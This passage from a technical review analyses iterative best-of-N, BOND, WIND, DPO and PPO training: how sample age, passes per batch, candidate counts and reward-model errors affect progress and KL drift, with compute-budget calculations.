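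Ties arise when two outputs share a score or when the model writes the same output twice. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) derives the exact distribution for these cases. If every distinct output has its own rank, $y$ wins with probability $p_{\le}(y)^N-p_{<}(y)^N$, where $p_{\le}(y)$ is the probability that a random output ranks no higher than $y$, and $p_{<}(y)$ is the probability that it ranks strictly below $y$. For the model that writes a threat with probability 0.9 and a better message with probability 0.1, best-of-4 raises the probability of the better message to $1-0.9^4$, or about 0.34. The KL divergence is 0.22, about a third of the value given by the formula that assumes no ties.

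When a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, ties are usual. Best-of-4 sampling raises a 10% success rate to 34%, but it can't rank one correct answer above another.

Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N also solves its own KL-penalised problem. Apart from a correction for ties, the reward in that problem is $\log F$ and the penalty coefficient is $\beta=1/(N-1)$, so a larger $N$ acts like a weaker penalty. Stretching the scale of the original reward has no effect because only the ranking of the outputs matters. The logarithm gives the largest gains for improving low-ranked outputs. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises the reward by 3.9, while moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7.

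### One old batch against several fresh ones

Training minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, averaged over the winners. With enough winners, this loss is lowest when the policy produces each output as often as that output wins, and the average gradient there is zero. The current policy does not affect this target. Once the model reaches $F^N$, further gradient steps on the same winners leave it there.

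With $N$ fixed, drawing more outputs from the old policy doesn't help either, because their winners follow the same distribution. No number of old batches can match even two fresh rounds, whereas in the toy calculation for DPO, about 315 batches from the initial policy could match five fresh ones.

A fresh round starts from a policy whose rewards already follow $F^N$, so the reward of the best of $N$ outputs follows $(F^N)^N=F^{N^2}$. After $k$ rounds of perfect imitation, the rewards follow $F^{N^k}$. The table gives the results for $N=4$, measured against the original top 1% of outputs.

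| Rounds | Equivalent selection from the initial policy | Share in the top 1%, fresh samples | Share in the top 1%, first batch reused | KL divergence from the initial policy, fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | best-of-4 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.64 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 14.9% | 3.9% | 1.84 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 47.4% | 3.9% | 3.17 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 92.4% | 3.9% | 4.55 |

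Four rounds need 16 outputs per prompt in total, whereas a single round would need 256 to reach the same policy. The four rounds need fewer because training stores the result of each selection in the model before the next round begins.

Even a delay of one round greatly slows improvement in this ideal case. Suppose training is asynchronous, so that from the second round on the model trains on winners from the policy before the current one. The target distribution is then $F^4$ in the first two rounds and $F^{16}$ in the next two. After four rounds the share in the top 1% is 14.9% instead of 92.4%.

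### Stopping short of the target

Real rounds end well before the model matches the winners. A simple way to represent this is to let each pass over the batch close 20% of the remaining gap between the model and the best-of-4 distribution. A rare output near the top of the ranking is four times as probable under that distribution, so after $T$ passes its probability has grown by a factor of

$$1+3\,(1-0.8^{T})$$

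As long as the output stays rare, the factors from successive fresh rounds multiply.

| Passes per batch (T) | Growth in one round | Growth after 5 batches | Growth after 10 passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 39 | 39 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 250 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 670 | 3.7 |

More passes over each batch always produce more growth when the number of samples is fixed. When the number of gradient steps is fixed instead, one pass per batch produces about 30 times as much growth as ten passes per batch, because the first pass over a new batch multiplies the total gain so far by 1.6, while the tenth pass over an old batch adds only 0.08 to the growth factor.

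A delay also does less harm when updates are smaller. If each round closes only 2% of the gap, the output's probability grows by 6.0% per round with fresh samples and by about 5.6% with samples one round old. The loss was large in the ideal case because each round moved the policy a long way.

In this model, an extra pass never does harm per sample, because every pass moves the policy towards the true distribution of winners. A real batch is finite and has only one winner per prompt, so the loss is lowest when the policy writes each prompt's winner with probability 1. Early passes can teach the policy what the winners have in common, such as politeness or giving a reason, but at some point it can reduce the loss further only by memorising their wording.

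Complete memorisation would not lower the average score on the training prompts. The recorded winner is in the top 1% for 3.9% of prompts, so a model that repeats it word for word would produce top-1% outputs as often as a perfect imitator. But the perfect imitator would occasionally produce one for every prompt, while the memorising model would produce them only for the same 3.9% of prompts. Sampling fresh candidates from the memorising model in the next round would give four copies of the same text for each prompt, so selecting the best would change nothing.

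Partial memorisation has a weaker version of the same effect. If the model writes one output 95% of the time, all four candidates are identical in 81% of draws. The model may also do worse on new prompts, where the memorised wording doesn't help. How many passes the model can make over a batch before these problems appear depends on how many distinct winners the batch has and how quickly the model memorises them, so the number has to be found by experiments such as those in which Tajwar and colleagues varied $T$.

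### From filtered imitation to a moving anchor

Two methods from 2023, RAFT and ReST, trained language models over repeated rounds on filtered sets of their own outputs. Tajwar and colleagues note that methods of this kind take several gradient steps before the model generates new outputs, so sample reuse was part of the design.

ReST can keep the $K$ highest-scoring of the $N$ outputs sampled for a prompt, instead of only the best one. Keeping more outputs gives the model more varied examples, which should delay memorisation, but it weakens the selection. If training gives the kept outputs equal weight, no output can become more than $N/K$ times as probable in one round. With four samples, keeping two instead of one lowers this limit from four times to two.

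BOND (best-of-N distillation) explicitly trains the policy to match the winner distribution. Its loss combines imitation of winners with a reinforcement-learning term that scores the current policy's own outputs by their rank among the candidates. Sessa and colleagues tested this mixture on XSum, a summarisation task, with $N=8$. Imitation alone raised the average log rank of the policy's outputs considerably less than the mixture did, which suggests that the imitation runs also fell short of the winner distribution.

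The candidates come from a policy called the anchor. In the basic method, the anchor remains the initial model throughout. Iterative BOND periodically replaces the anchor with the current model, and each replacement starts a new round, as defined in the table above.

Sessa and colleagues compared the two versions on the same summarisation task. The iterative runs used $n=2$ or $n=4$ candidates and updated the anchor every 1,000 steps, so the candidates were 0 to 999 steps old. The other runs kept the initial anchor and used $N=4$, 8 or 16. Reward levelled off in all the fixed-anchor runs, soonest with $N=4$. Reward kept rising in the iterative runs, and rose faster with $n=4$ than with $n=2$.

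The algebra predicts this pattern. The result also shows that training can still progress on candidates a few hundred steps old, provided that the anchor eventually moves. However, moving the anchor did not increase the reward at a given KL divergence, because both versions followed essentially the same curve and the iterative runs went further along it. This also fits the algebra, since repeated rounds of best-of-4 pass through the same policies as a single selection with a larger $N$.

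A small $n$ also makes the target easier to estimate. BOND requires estimating where an output ranks among the anchor's outputs, and the experiments used 16 samples per prompt for this. Sixteen samples can't reliably separate the top 1% from the top 5%, and that difference matters a great deal when $n=256$ and the target raises the rank to the power 255. With $n=2$ the power is 1, so a rough estimate is enough.

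J-BOND, the practical version, draws only two outputs from the anchor and one from the current policy. It trains the policy to imitate the better anchor output, and it gives the policy's output a reward of $-\log 16$ if both anchor outputs score higher and 0 otherwise. A median output scores below both anchor outputs a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is $-\frac14\log 16=\log\frac12$, which is the logarithm of its rank.

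J-BOND also replaces the sudden anchor updates with a running average of the model's parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}}\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}}+\eta\,\theta$$

An averaged anchor combines many past versions of the model, so its outputs have no exact age, but a larger $\eta$ makes it follow the current model more closely. On Gemma 2B, reward rose faster at larger values of $\eta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, $\eta=0.02$ gave the same growth in reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, with a clearly lower KL divergence from the initial model. Two anchors can therefore lag by similar amounts and still differ in how far the model drifts for the same reward. In all these results, reward is the reward model's score, which may not reflect the quality of the outputs.

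### Where repeated rounds end

Without restraint, $F^{N^k}$ eventually puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, also analyse a version that mixes some of the initial policy back in after each round:

$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\big(\pi_k^{\text{BoN}}\big)^{\alpha_1}\,\pi_k^{\alpha_2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2}$$

They prove that, with suitable exponents, the rounds converge to an equilibrium. Its policy maximises its own average log-probability of matching or beating an opponent's output, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, when the opponent is an identical copy. Such a policy satisfies

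$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,F_\pi^{1/\beta}$$

where $F_\pi$ is an output's rank among the policy's own outputs. A single round of best-of-N has the same form, except that it ranks outputs against the initial policy.

Mixing stops the drift only if it is strong enough. Yang and colleagues set the exponents from $\beta$ and a step size $\eta$, and the reference policy's exponent is $\beta\eta/(1+\beta\eta)$. Suppose there are no ties and the current rewards follow $F^a$. The next round's exponent is then

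$$a'=\frac{(1+\eta)\,a+\beta\eta}{1+\beta\eta}$$

With $\eta=1$ and $\beta=1.25$, $a$ settles at 5, so the model stays at best-of-5 however many rounds follow. With $\beta=0.5$, $a$ grows by at least a third every round, and the policy still reaches the top of the ranking, but more slowly. In this idealisation, $\beta=1$ is the threshold between settling at a fixed $a$ and growing without limit.

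The WIND (win rate dominance) algorithm looks for a closely related equilibrium, in which the probability of winning replaces its logarithm. For small $\beta$ the two equilibria nearly coincide. Using the plain probability reduces the computation needed for training. SPPO, an earlier self-play method, estimates how often an output wins by drawing many rivals and averaging the results. WIND draws one rival per output and fits the result by least squares. The individual results are noisy, but the best least-squares prediction of a noisy quantity is its average, so the regression does the averaging and two outputs per prompt are enough.

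Yang and colleagues prove that when the preference model has no errors, the number of samples needed to reach an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, measured as a KL divergence from the equilibrium, grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The constants make this result hard to use for planning. The guarantee requires $\eta\le\beta$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the error from the starting point shrinks by at most 1% per round. Another constant is exponential in $1/\beta$. If the preference model does make errors, the bound has an extra term equal to $2/\beta$ times the largest error, and adding rounds or samples does not reduce this term.

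The experiments ran for only three rounds. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round, and a separate preference model judged the answers. The table gives scores after rounds one and three on GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (common-sense sentence completion) and MT-Bench (conversation).

| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 75.4 → 74.9 | 79.8 → 80.9 | 8.03 → 7.91 |
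| J-BOND variant | 76.1 → 76.1 | 77.7 → 77.4 | 7.86 → 7.78 |
| WIND | 75.8 → 77.2 | 78.7 → 79.3 | 7.99 → 8.20 |

WIND improved on all three tests and, according to Yang and colleagues, took less time to generate its data. However, the differences are small and reported without margins of error. All three methods work in successive rounds, so the flat and falling scores suggest that new rounds do not guarantee better results outside the measure that training optimises.

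### When the reward model is wrong

Repeated selection also amplifies errors in the ranking. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to a kind of worthless output that the initial policy produces once in 1,000 draws. Best-of-4 picks such an output 0.4% of the time. After four perfect fresh rounds, equivalent to best-of-256, the share is 23%, and after five rounds it is 64%. The share stays at 0.4% if the model trains only on winners from the initial policy, but reusing those old samples also limits the model's progress.

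*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for a single selection from a fixed model. The result also applies to several rounds of training if the reward model stays the same and each round trains the policy to match the best-of-$N$ distribution exactly, because $k$ such rounds give the same output distribution as one best-of-$N^k$ selection from the initial policy.

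Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on outputs from the initial policy, and let rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Coverage here is the density ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ averaged over the outputs of a good comparison policy $\pi^*$, and $C$ stands for that average. Once $N$ is large enough relative to $C$, the true reward of best-of-N falls short of the comparison policy's by at most the order of

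$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows because a good output is more likely to appear among more draws. The second term grows because selection can make an output up to $N$ times as probable, and selection favours outputs that the reward model scores too highly. A reward error that is small on average over the initial policy's outputs can therefore be large among the selected outputs.

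The two terms balance when $N$ is proportional to $(R_{\max}C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the reward model's error falls to an eighth, the best $N$ quadruples. Each round multiplies the effective $N$, so one more perfect round of best-of-4 would produce the same increase. By this measure, a much better reward model justifies only slightly more rounds.

Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss does grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, as the bound allows, and others in which no choice of $N$ brings it below the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. A better selection rule can reduce the loss to the order of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ comes close to that if the largest and average density ratios are both small.

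Their experiments used questions with checkable answers. Learned reward models selected the answers, and correctness served as the true reward. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K first rose with $N$ and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. At $N=8192$, the equivalent of six and a half perfect rounds of best-of-4, the accuracy of a small model, Phi-3-Mini, was 5.6% lower than without selection. With a stronger reward model of 7 billion parameters, it was 13.1% higher at the same $N$. The safe number of rounds therefore depends heavily on the reward model, and developers may not be able to tell from the scores they see during training that they have exceeded it.

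Huang and colleagues' alternative controls the strength of selection with a parameter separate from the number of draws. It accepts an output with a probability that rises linearly with its score above a threshold, rather than always taking the top one. In theory, this keeps extra draws from pushing the true reward below a guaranteed level. With the weak reward model and a tuned parameter, the 5.6% loss on GSM8K became a gain of 0.9%, though the margin of error was about as large as the gain. With the two strongest reward models, plain best-of-N did about as well or slightly better on GSM8K.

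## Spending a fixed budget on samples, gradient steps and candidates

A training run divides its computing budget between generating outputs, scoring them and updating the model. Developers control the division mainly through the number of samples per round, passes over each batch and candidates per prompt. The algebra of best-of-N training suggests that many short rounds should beat a few long ones, but this assumes that the model imitates its targets smoothly. Tajwar and colleagues tested the choice in networks that learn less smoothly, varying the samples per round ($B$) and the passes over each batch ($T$) separately in experiments ranging from a toy problem to ordinary preference data.

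### When a few steps of age matter

The toy problem is the artificial one described earlier, with ten-token outputs and a known reward. Its policy is a network with 0.9 million parameters. The tokens have numbers from 0 to 99, and an output's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards. There are two versions of the reward for a token $a$:

$$R_1(a)=e^{-((a-70)/10)^2},\qquad R_2(a)=e^{-((a-20)/10)^2}$$

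The starting policy mostly writes tokens numbered around 15. Token 15 earns 0.78 under $R_2$ but almost nothing under $R_1$. At the start, the best token under $R_1$ (token 70) is about an eighth as probable as the best token under $R_2$ (token 20). A perfect output repeats the best token ten times, so the perfect output for $R_1$ is initially about a billion times less probable than the one for $R_2$.

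Tajwar and colleagues trained this network on the best of ten candidates, keeping the total amount of data fixed. Under both versions, the network learned faster and reached higher reward with small, frequent rounds. Large rounds did much more damage under $R_1$ than under $R_2$, probably because the first batch for $R_2$ already contains nearly ideal tokens, so imitating it for a while does little harm. Under $R_1$, the early winners are only slightly better than the rest, and the model needs a series of improved batches to reach token 70.

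Three language-model tasks followed, in which the true reward depended only on output length. The models trained against a reward model that had been learned from preference pairs, so its scores could be wrong.

| Task | Best length | Preference data | Effect of larger rounds on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible | Similar to the starting model's outputs | Slower learning, lower true reward |
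| Mode Length | 203, the dataset average | Similar to the starting model's outputs | Little difference |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | 95% cut to a random, mostly short length | Slower learning, with larger gaps than in Min Length |

The Min Length runs used mini-batches of 64 and rounds of 64, 128, 192 or 256 samples. Each round was used for one pass, so the refresh interval was one to four steps and no sample was more than three steps old. Even so, the reward model's score rose visibly faster with rounds of 64 and 128 than with rounds of 192 and 256. REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression followed the same pattern across the three tasks, apart from some unstable runs. In Mode Length, the unstable runs were sometimes the ones with the freshest data.

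The last test used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences between answers to instructions. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated the answers, and a separate "gold" reward model replaced human judges. Larger rounds again lowered the final gold reward, for both reward-weighted regression and REINFORCE. Tajwar and colleagues expect most real preference data to resemble the difficult case, where the best outputs are unlikely at the start, because preference labels tend to favour answers much longer than usual. The AlpacaFarm result fits that expectation, but it comes from one dataset and one fairly small model.

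### Several passes over the same samples

In the experiments so far, the optimiser used each sample once. To test reuse, Tajwar and colleagues kept the batch and increased the number of passes over it. In the toy problem they used reward-weighted regression and drew 100 batches in every run. More passes generally slowed learning per gradient step, though five passes did better than two, and ten did better than seven. They averaged results over five random seeds and searched ten learning rates for each experiment, from 0.00001 to 0.3. If runs with different numbers of passes ended up with different learning rates, that alone could have changed their order, so the ranking of neighbouring values means little.

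The methods differed more clearly on the Min Length task. PPO did about as well with eight passes as with one. Best-of-N training improved when $T$ rose from 1 to 2 but did worse with many passes. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this decline to likelihood training, which pulls the model towards the policy that generated the batch.

Tajwar and colleagues say that a second pass improves results for a given sampling budget, but they plot results against gradient steps. If a second pass came out ahead at the same number of gradient steps, it would mean that training again on old winners helped more than training on new ones. That would be a surprisingly strong result, and chance may account for part of it.

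On Skew Length, two and four passes also beat one, but PPO became unstable with eight. PPO therefore doesn't tolerate that much reuse on every task, and large rounds had also done more harm on this one.

### Why reuse hurt PPO less than large rounds

The PPO results on Min Length are odd when compared. The appendix lists a batch of 64 as the standard for all methods, with no separate figure for the reuse runs. The training code splits those 64 samples into eight groups of eight and adds up their gradients before each update, so one pass is one gradient step. If the reuse runs used this standard, they compare with the large-round runs as follows.

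| PPO run on Min Length | Refresh interval (S) | Ages | Average age | Result against B = 64, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 256, T = 1 | 4 | 0–3 | 1.5 | Worse |
| B = 64, T = 8 | 8 | 0–7 | 3.5 | Similar |

The run with older data did better, although it had seen only an eighth as many samples at each gradient step. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of reuse to its clipping of importance ratios. But PPO clips in both kinds of run, so if clipping is enough to make samples of age 7 harmless, it should also have protected the run whose oldest samples had age 3.

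The explanation could still hold if clipping removes many reused samples but few that are waiting for their first use in a large round. Each pass over a sample changes that sample's own probability, so its ratio soon reaches the edge of the clipping range. Before a sample's first use, its probability changes only through updates on other samples, so its ratio may stay within the range even as its information becomes outdated.

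Clipping could explain why reuse did no damage, but it can't explain the speed of the run with $T=8$. A clipped sample contributes no gradient from the reward, so if clipping had removed most of the seven extra passes, the run would have progressed at roughly an eighth of the normal speed per gradient step. It progressed at about the normal speed, so most of the reused samples must still have been contributing.

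Other details may have differed along with $B$. Tajwar and colleagues normalised rewards using the mean and variance of each online batch, and their PPO adjusted its KL penalty automatically during training. Both could behave differently when a round is four times as large. They also tried five learning rates for PPO, and a rate that suits rounds of 64 may not suit rounds of 256. Experiments that tried several values of $T$ at each of several values of $B$, and recorded how many tokens PPO clipped, could separate these explanations. Without them, the clipping explanation is at best incomplete, and the results don't justify a general rule that PPO can safely make eight passes.

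### Many small rounds or a few large ones

Rounds of 64 to 256 samples are small for iterative DPO, where the model often writes tens of thousands of answers before training on any of them. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the size of rounds on that larger scale, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. In each round, the current model wrote new instructions and several answers to each, the ranking model PairRM picked the best and worst answers, and DPO made one pass over the resulting pairs.

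They kept the total number of pairs the same in every run. Splitting them into more, smaller rounds led to higher peak scores and more stable training. Below a certain round size, further reductions brought only marginal gains and required more switching between generation and training. They settled on 20,000 pairs per round and 256 pairs per gradient step, which gives a refresh interval of about 78 steps.

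This agrees in direction with the results of Tajwar and colleagues, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sample age. Each new round also replaced DPO's reference policy with the latest model, so runs with more rounds were less constrained to stay close to the original model. Each round also used instructions that the latest model had written. Shen and colleagues credit both the newer reference policy and the newer samples.

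The extra rounds also made the answers much longer. Some of the increase began before any iteration. In a single round with 60,000 pairs, Shen and colleagues replaced answers from other models with answers from the model in training and kept PairRM as the judge.

| Source of the answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length-corrected win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 16.4% | 20.8% | 1,623 |
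| The model in training | 25.2% | 23.7% | 2,198 |

The plain win rate rose by 8.8 percentage points, but the length-corrected rate rose by only 2.9. Without the correction, the improvement from the model's own samples would have looked about three times as large. Iterative training then made the problem worse, and Shen and colleagues warn that excessive length can reduce performance and halt further progress.

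They suspect the cause is that a model's own answers are too similar to one another. On a measure of sentence similarity, the preferred and rejected answers scored 0.86 when the model had written both and 0.64 when they came from other models. A ranking model can't easily distinguish such similar answers, yet DPO still pushes their probabilities apart. Fresh samples therefore have a drawback, because two samples from the same policy may differ in little besides length.

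Their remedy changes the DPO loss. Let $s_\theta=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$ be the current model's preference for the better-ranked answer, and let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference policy. The AIPO loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}}\,]\big)-\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred answer. With $\alpha=\lambda=0$ it is ordinary DPO. A positive $\alpha$ gives more weight to pairs on which the reference policy already agrees with the ranking, and less to pairs on which it disagrees. Long answers tend to have low total probability, so the change often reduces the weight of pairs in which the longer answer won. The final term discourages the model from lowering the probability of preferred answers along with that of rejected ones.

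The new loss gave mixed results on length. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, AIPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 46.2%, against 38.8% for the self-play method SPPO, and its answers were slightly shorter. Starting from Mistral 7B, it reached 29.6% against SPPO's 28.5%, but its answers were longer, averaging 2,423 characters against 2,163.

### Using hardware that would otherwise be idle

Methods are easy to compare when they use equal numbers of samples or gradient steps, but developers often have a fixed set of processors and want the best model by a certain time. If some processors generate outputs while others train, the faster group has to wait. Noukhovitch and colleagues looked for useful work that the waiting processors could do.

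In their summarisation task, a gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters set the standard of quality. They used it to relabel pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a smaller reward model on those labels, and trained the policy on the smaller model's scores. The gold model's scores determined how often the policy's summaries beat human-written ones. They estimated the policy's KL divergence from the starting model by measuring how improbable the policy's summaries were under the starting model.

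With PPO and one use per sample, longer rounds lowered the win rate, although rounds of one and two mini-batches gave similar results. All the runs lay on roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, but runs with older samples moved along it more slowly.

When generation is the bottleneck, the training processors are idle part of the time and can make extra passes over the same samples. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested one, two and three updates per mini-batch using online DPO, which labels fresh pairs with the reward model. For the same number of samples, extra updates raised the win rate of the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, but they do not report the same gain for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. At all three sizes, more updates led to a higher KL divergence at a given win rate.

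Part of the extra drift may come from the age of the samples, because generation and training overlapped in these runs. Samples were one step old with one update per mini-batch, but three to five steps old with three updates. Reuse and delay therefore increased together, and their effects on drift can't be separated in this experiment.

The opposite problem arose with the largest model, where training on three processors took twice as long as generating on one, so the generating processor was idle half the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used that idle time to generate $K=4$ summaries per prompt instead of 2. They trained only on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries, so the extra ones didn't increase the compute needed for training.

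The average reward gap between the two selected summaries roughly doubled, which is about what we would expect if scores follow a normal distribution. The expected gap between the best and worst draws is then 1.13 standard deviations for two draws and 2.06 for four. Eight draws would give 2.85, only 38% more than four. The DPO loss does not use the size of the gap, but when the gap is wider, the reward model is less likely to have ranked the pair wrongly, and the two summaries probably differ in more than wording.

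With four candidates, the model learned so quickly that Noukhovitch and colleagues halved both the learning rate and the number of steps. The model reached the same win rate in just over half the time. Doubling the candidates and halving the steps leaves the number of generated summaries unchanged, so the time saved came entirely from training on fewer pairs. They also report a speed 2.5 times that of synchronous training, but that figure includes the gains from running generation and training at the same time and from using a faster generation library.

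The drawback was again a higher KL divergence at the same win rate. The difference shrank as models grew but was still visible at 2.8 billion parameters. One possible reason is that the best of four samples is further from the sampling policy than the best of two, with a KL divergence of 0.64 instead of 0.19 by the best-of-N formula. The loss also pushes the model away from the worst of four, which is more extreme than the worse of two.

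### How many steps one batch can support

More recent evidence suggests that the usual few updates on a batch can leave much of its value unused. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, used mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the rewards had none of the errors of a learned preference model. They collected 16 solutions to each of 1,000 problems and kept training on that fixed batch. Their main tests used two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, that were already strong at mathematics.

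Accuracy kept improving for dozens of gradient steps, compared with the four or so described as common practice. In one case accuracy had fallen after six steps but rose with longer training, so a developer who stopped at six would have concluded that reuse was harmful. Eventually the token probabilities drifted far from those of the sampling policy, and accuracy stopped rising.

How many passes "dozens of steps" represents depends on the mini-batch size. Chen and colleagues tried mini-batches of 32, 64 and 256 problems, so a single pass takes between about 4 and 32 steps, and forty steps could be little more than one pass or as many as ten. The result is therefore evidence that a large batch can remain useful for many steps, but weaker evidence that the same sample is worth using ten times. The gain also varied greatly between losses. On one contest, using the same batch, the 4-billion-parameter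 model rose from 56.0% to 57.8% with GRPO and to 67.6% with a cross-entropy loss.

Training heavily on one batch also affected how much the model gained from the next. The table gives average accuracy on three contests, with the KL divergence from the starting model in brackets. The starting model averaged 67.9%.

| Method | After batch 1 | After batch 2 | After batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many updates on each batch | 73.8% (0.041) | 74.0% (0.054) | – |
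| Many updates, then distillation | 71.1% (0.010) | 73.6% (0.026) | 76.4% (0.037) |

Chen and colleagues' second method uses the heavily trained model as a teacher. They return to the model that generated the batch and train it on the same solutions for about ten steps, setting each token's advantage to the change in its log-probability under the teacher. This keeps some of the gain with much less drift. After two batches, the plain method was still slightly ahead but had almost stopped improving, while the distilled model continued to gain.

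Chen and colleagues also timed their 3-billion-parameter runs against on-policy training. Each on-policy step took 800 seconds of generation and 300 seconds of updating, and after 15 hours the on-policy run had completed 50 steps and scored 67.2%. In about the same time, a run that generated samples for seven hours and then trained for 100 steps on that fixed batch scored 70.5%. Seven hours of generation would have produced enough samples for about 32 on-policy steps. With distillation, the score reached 73.3% after about 20 hours.

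The comparison is probably biased towards reuse. On-policy training barely helped these highly trained models, and its score fluctuated by more than a point between checkpoints. Chen and colleagues also chose their settings using the same contest that produced these scores. Still, tripling the updates per unit of generation did not ruin the model, at least within one large batch.

### What a second pass has to achieve

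Counting compute puts these results on a common scale. If sampling and scoring a batch takes 4 units of compute and one pass of updates over it takes 1, then a pass over a new batch takes 5 units, including sampling and scoring, while a second pass over the same batch takes only 1. The 4-to-1 ratio of sampling and scoring to updates applies to best-of-4 training if generating and scoring one output takes as much compute as training on one.

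A budget of 60 units buys twelve rounds with one pass, or ten rounds with two. Count the progress from a fresh step as 1 and the progress from a second pass as $p$. The first plan yields 12 and the second $10(1+p)$, so the second is better when $p$ exceeds 0.2. In general, with a sampling cost of $g$ and an update cost of $u$, a second pass pays when

$$p>\frac{u}{g+u}$$

At the costs that Chen and colleagues measured, 800 and 300 seconds, the threshold is 27%.

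If the second pass was worthwhile, it raised the round's average gain per unit of budget, and a third pass must beat that higher average, $(1+p)/(g+2u)$. In the earlier model of best-of-4 training, each pass closes 20% of the gap to the winner distribution. If gain is the logarithm of the factor by which a rare top output's probability grows, the second, third and fourth passes gain 56%, 36% and 25% as much as the first. The third pass needs more than 26% to be worthwhile and the fourth more than 27%, so the fourth narrowly fails and three passes are best.

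Generating candidates uses the same budget as training. If writing and scoring an output takes 1 unit and each training pass on the winner takes 1 unit, a round with $N$ candidates and $T$ passes takes $N+T$ units. The probability of a rare output at the very top of the ranking grows by a factor of $1+(N-1)(1-0.8^T)$ per round. The next table compares six ways to use 40 units per prompt.

| Candidates (N) | Passes (T) | Cost per round | Rounds | Total growth |
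|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 43 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 163 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 244 |
| 16 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 97 |

Moderate numbers of candidates and passes do best in this calculation because extreme values of either leave too little of the budget for new rounds. The best values depend on the assumed 20%, and the calculation ignores memorisation and errors in the reward model, so the table doesn't justify recommending six candidates to developers. But it shows why $N$ and $T$ have to be optimised together.

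Under this accounting, eight PPO steps on one batch in Min Length use 12 units, while eight steps on eight fresh batches use 40. If both make the same progress, reuse reduces the total by 70%. The same saving would be worthless in Skew Length, where eight passes made PPO unstable.

Round size affects the budget through the number of switches between generation and training, since larger rounds with one pass need just as many samples and updates as smaller ones. If each switch takes 1 unit of the budget, a step takes 6 units when every mini-batch is fresh and 5.25 when a round has four mini-batches. The larger round is worth using only if its steps achieve at least 87.5% as much on average. Shen and colleagues faced this trade-off when smaller rounds stopped bringing much improvement.

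When generation and training run at the same time on separate processors, a round takes only as long as the slower of the two. If generation takes 4 units of time and each training pass takes 1, the first four passes don't lengthen the round, so any progress they make speeds up training. A fifth pass would delay the next batch. The 20% threshold applies again if developers can move processors from one job to the other.

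These formulas omit the number of steps a method needs, which can matter more than the compute each step takes. On a single processor, Tajwar and colleagues found that offline DPO took 1.3 hours to converge on Min Length, while a version that kept sampling fresh pairs reached the same average length in 0.4 hours. On-policy reward-weighted regression, for which sampling became a bottleneck, took 15.5 hours and ended with much longer outputs.

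The value of $p$ should also include effects on later rounds. A pass that raises the score now but uses up much of the permitted KL divergence may have a low or negative value over a whole run. Noukhovitch and colleagues' extra updates had this drawback, as did Chen and colleagues' heavy training on their first batch. Chen and colleagues' gain from a second batch fell from 5.9 percentage points to 0.2.

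### When people label every batch

Extra passes over the same data are more worthwhile when people rank the outputs. Suppose that each round uses 95 units of the budget for human ranking, 4 for sampling and 1 for the update. A fresh step then uses 100 units and a second pass uses 1, so the second pass is worthwhile if it achieves more than 1% as much as the fresh step. In the best-of-4 model, the best number of passes rises from three to twelve.

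A developer shouldn't take the figure of twelve literally, because the calculation ignores memorisation. Expensive batches tend to be small, so memorisation will set in sooner. Another pass can then do harm, and a harmful pass isn't worthwhile however much the labels cost. Developers can look for the onset of memorisation by checking the model against human comparisons held out of training.

A learned reward model spreads the cost of human labels over many outputs. If people label outputs only once, before training, each later batch again costs only the 4 units for sampling and scoring, and the threshold for a second pass returns to 20% of a fresh step's progress. But the reward model may become less accurate as the policy changes. If people label one batch in ten and the reward model scores the others, a fresh step costs 14.5 units on average, and the threshold is about 7%.

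## How different training losses respond to old samples

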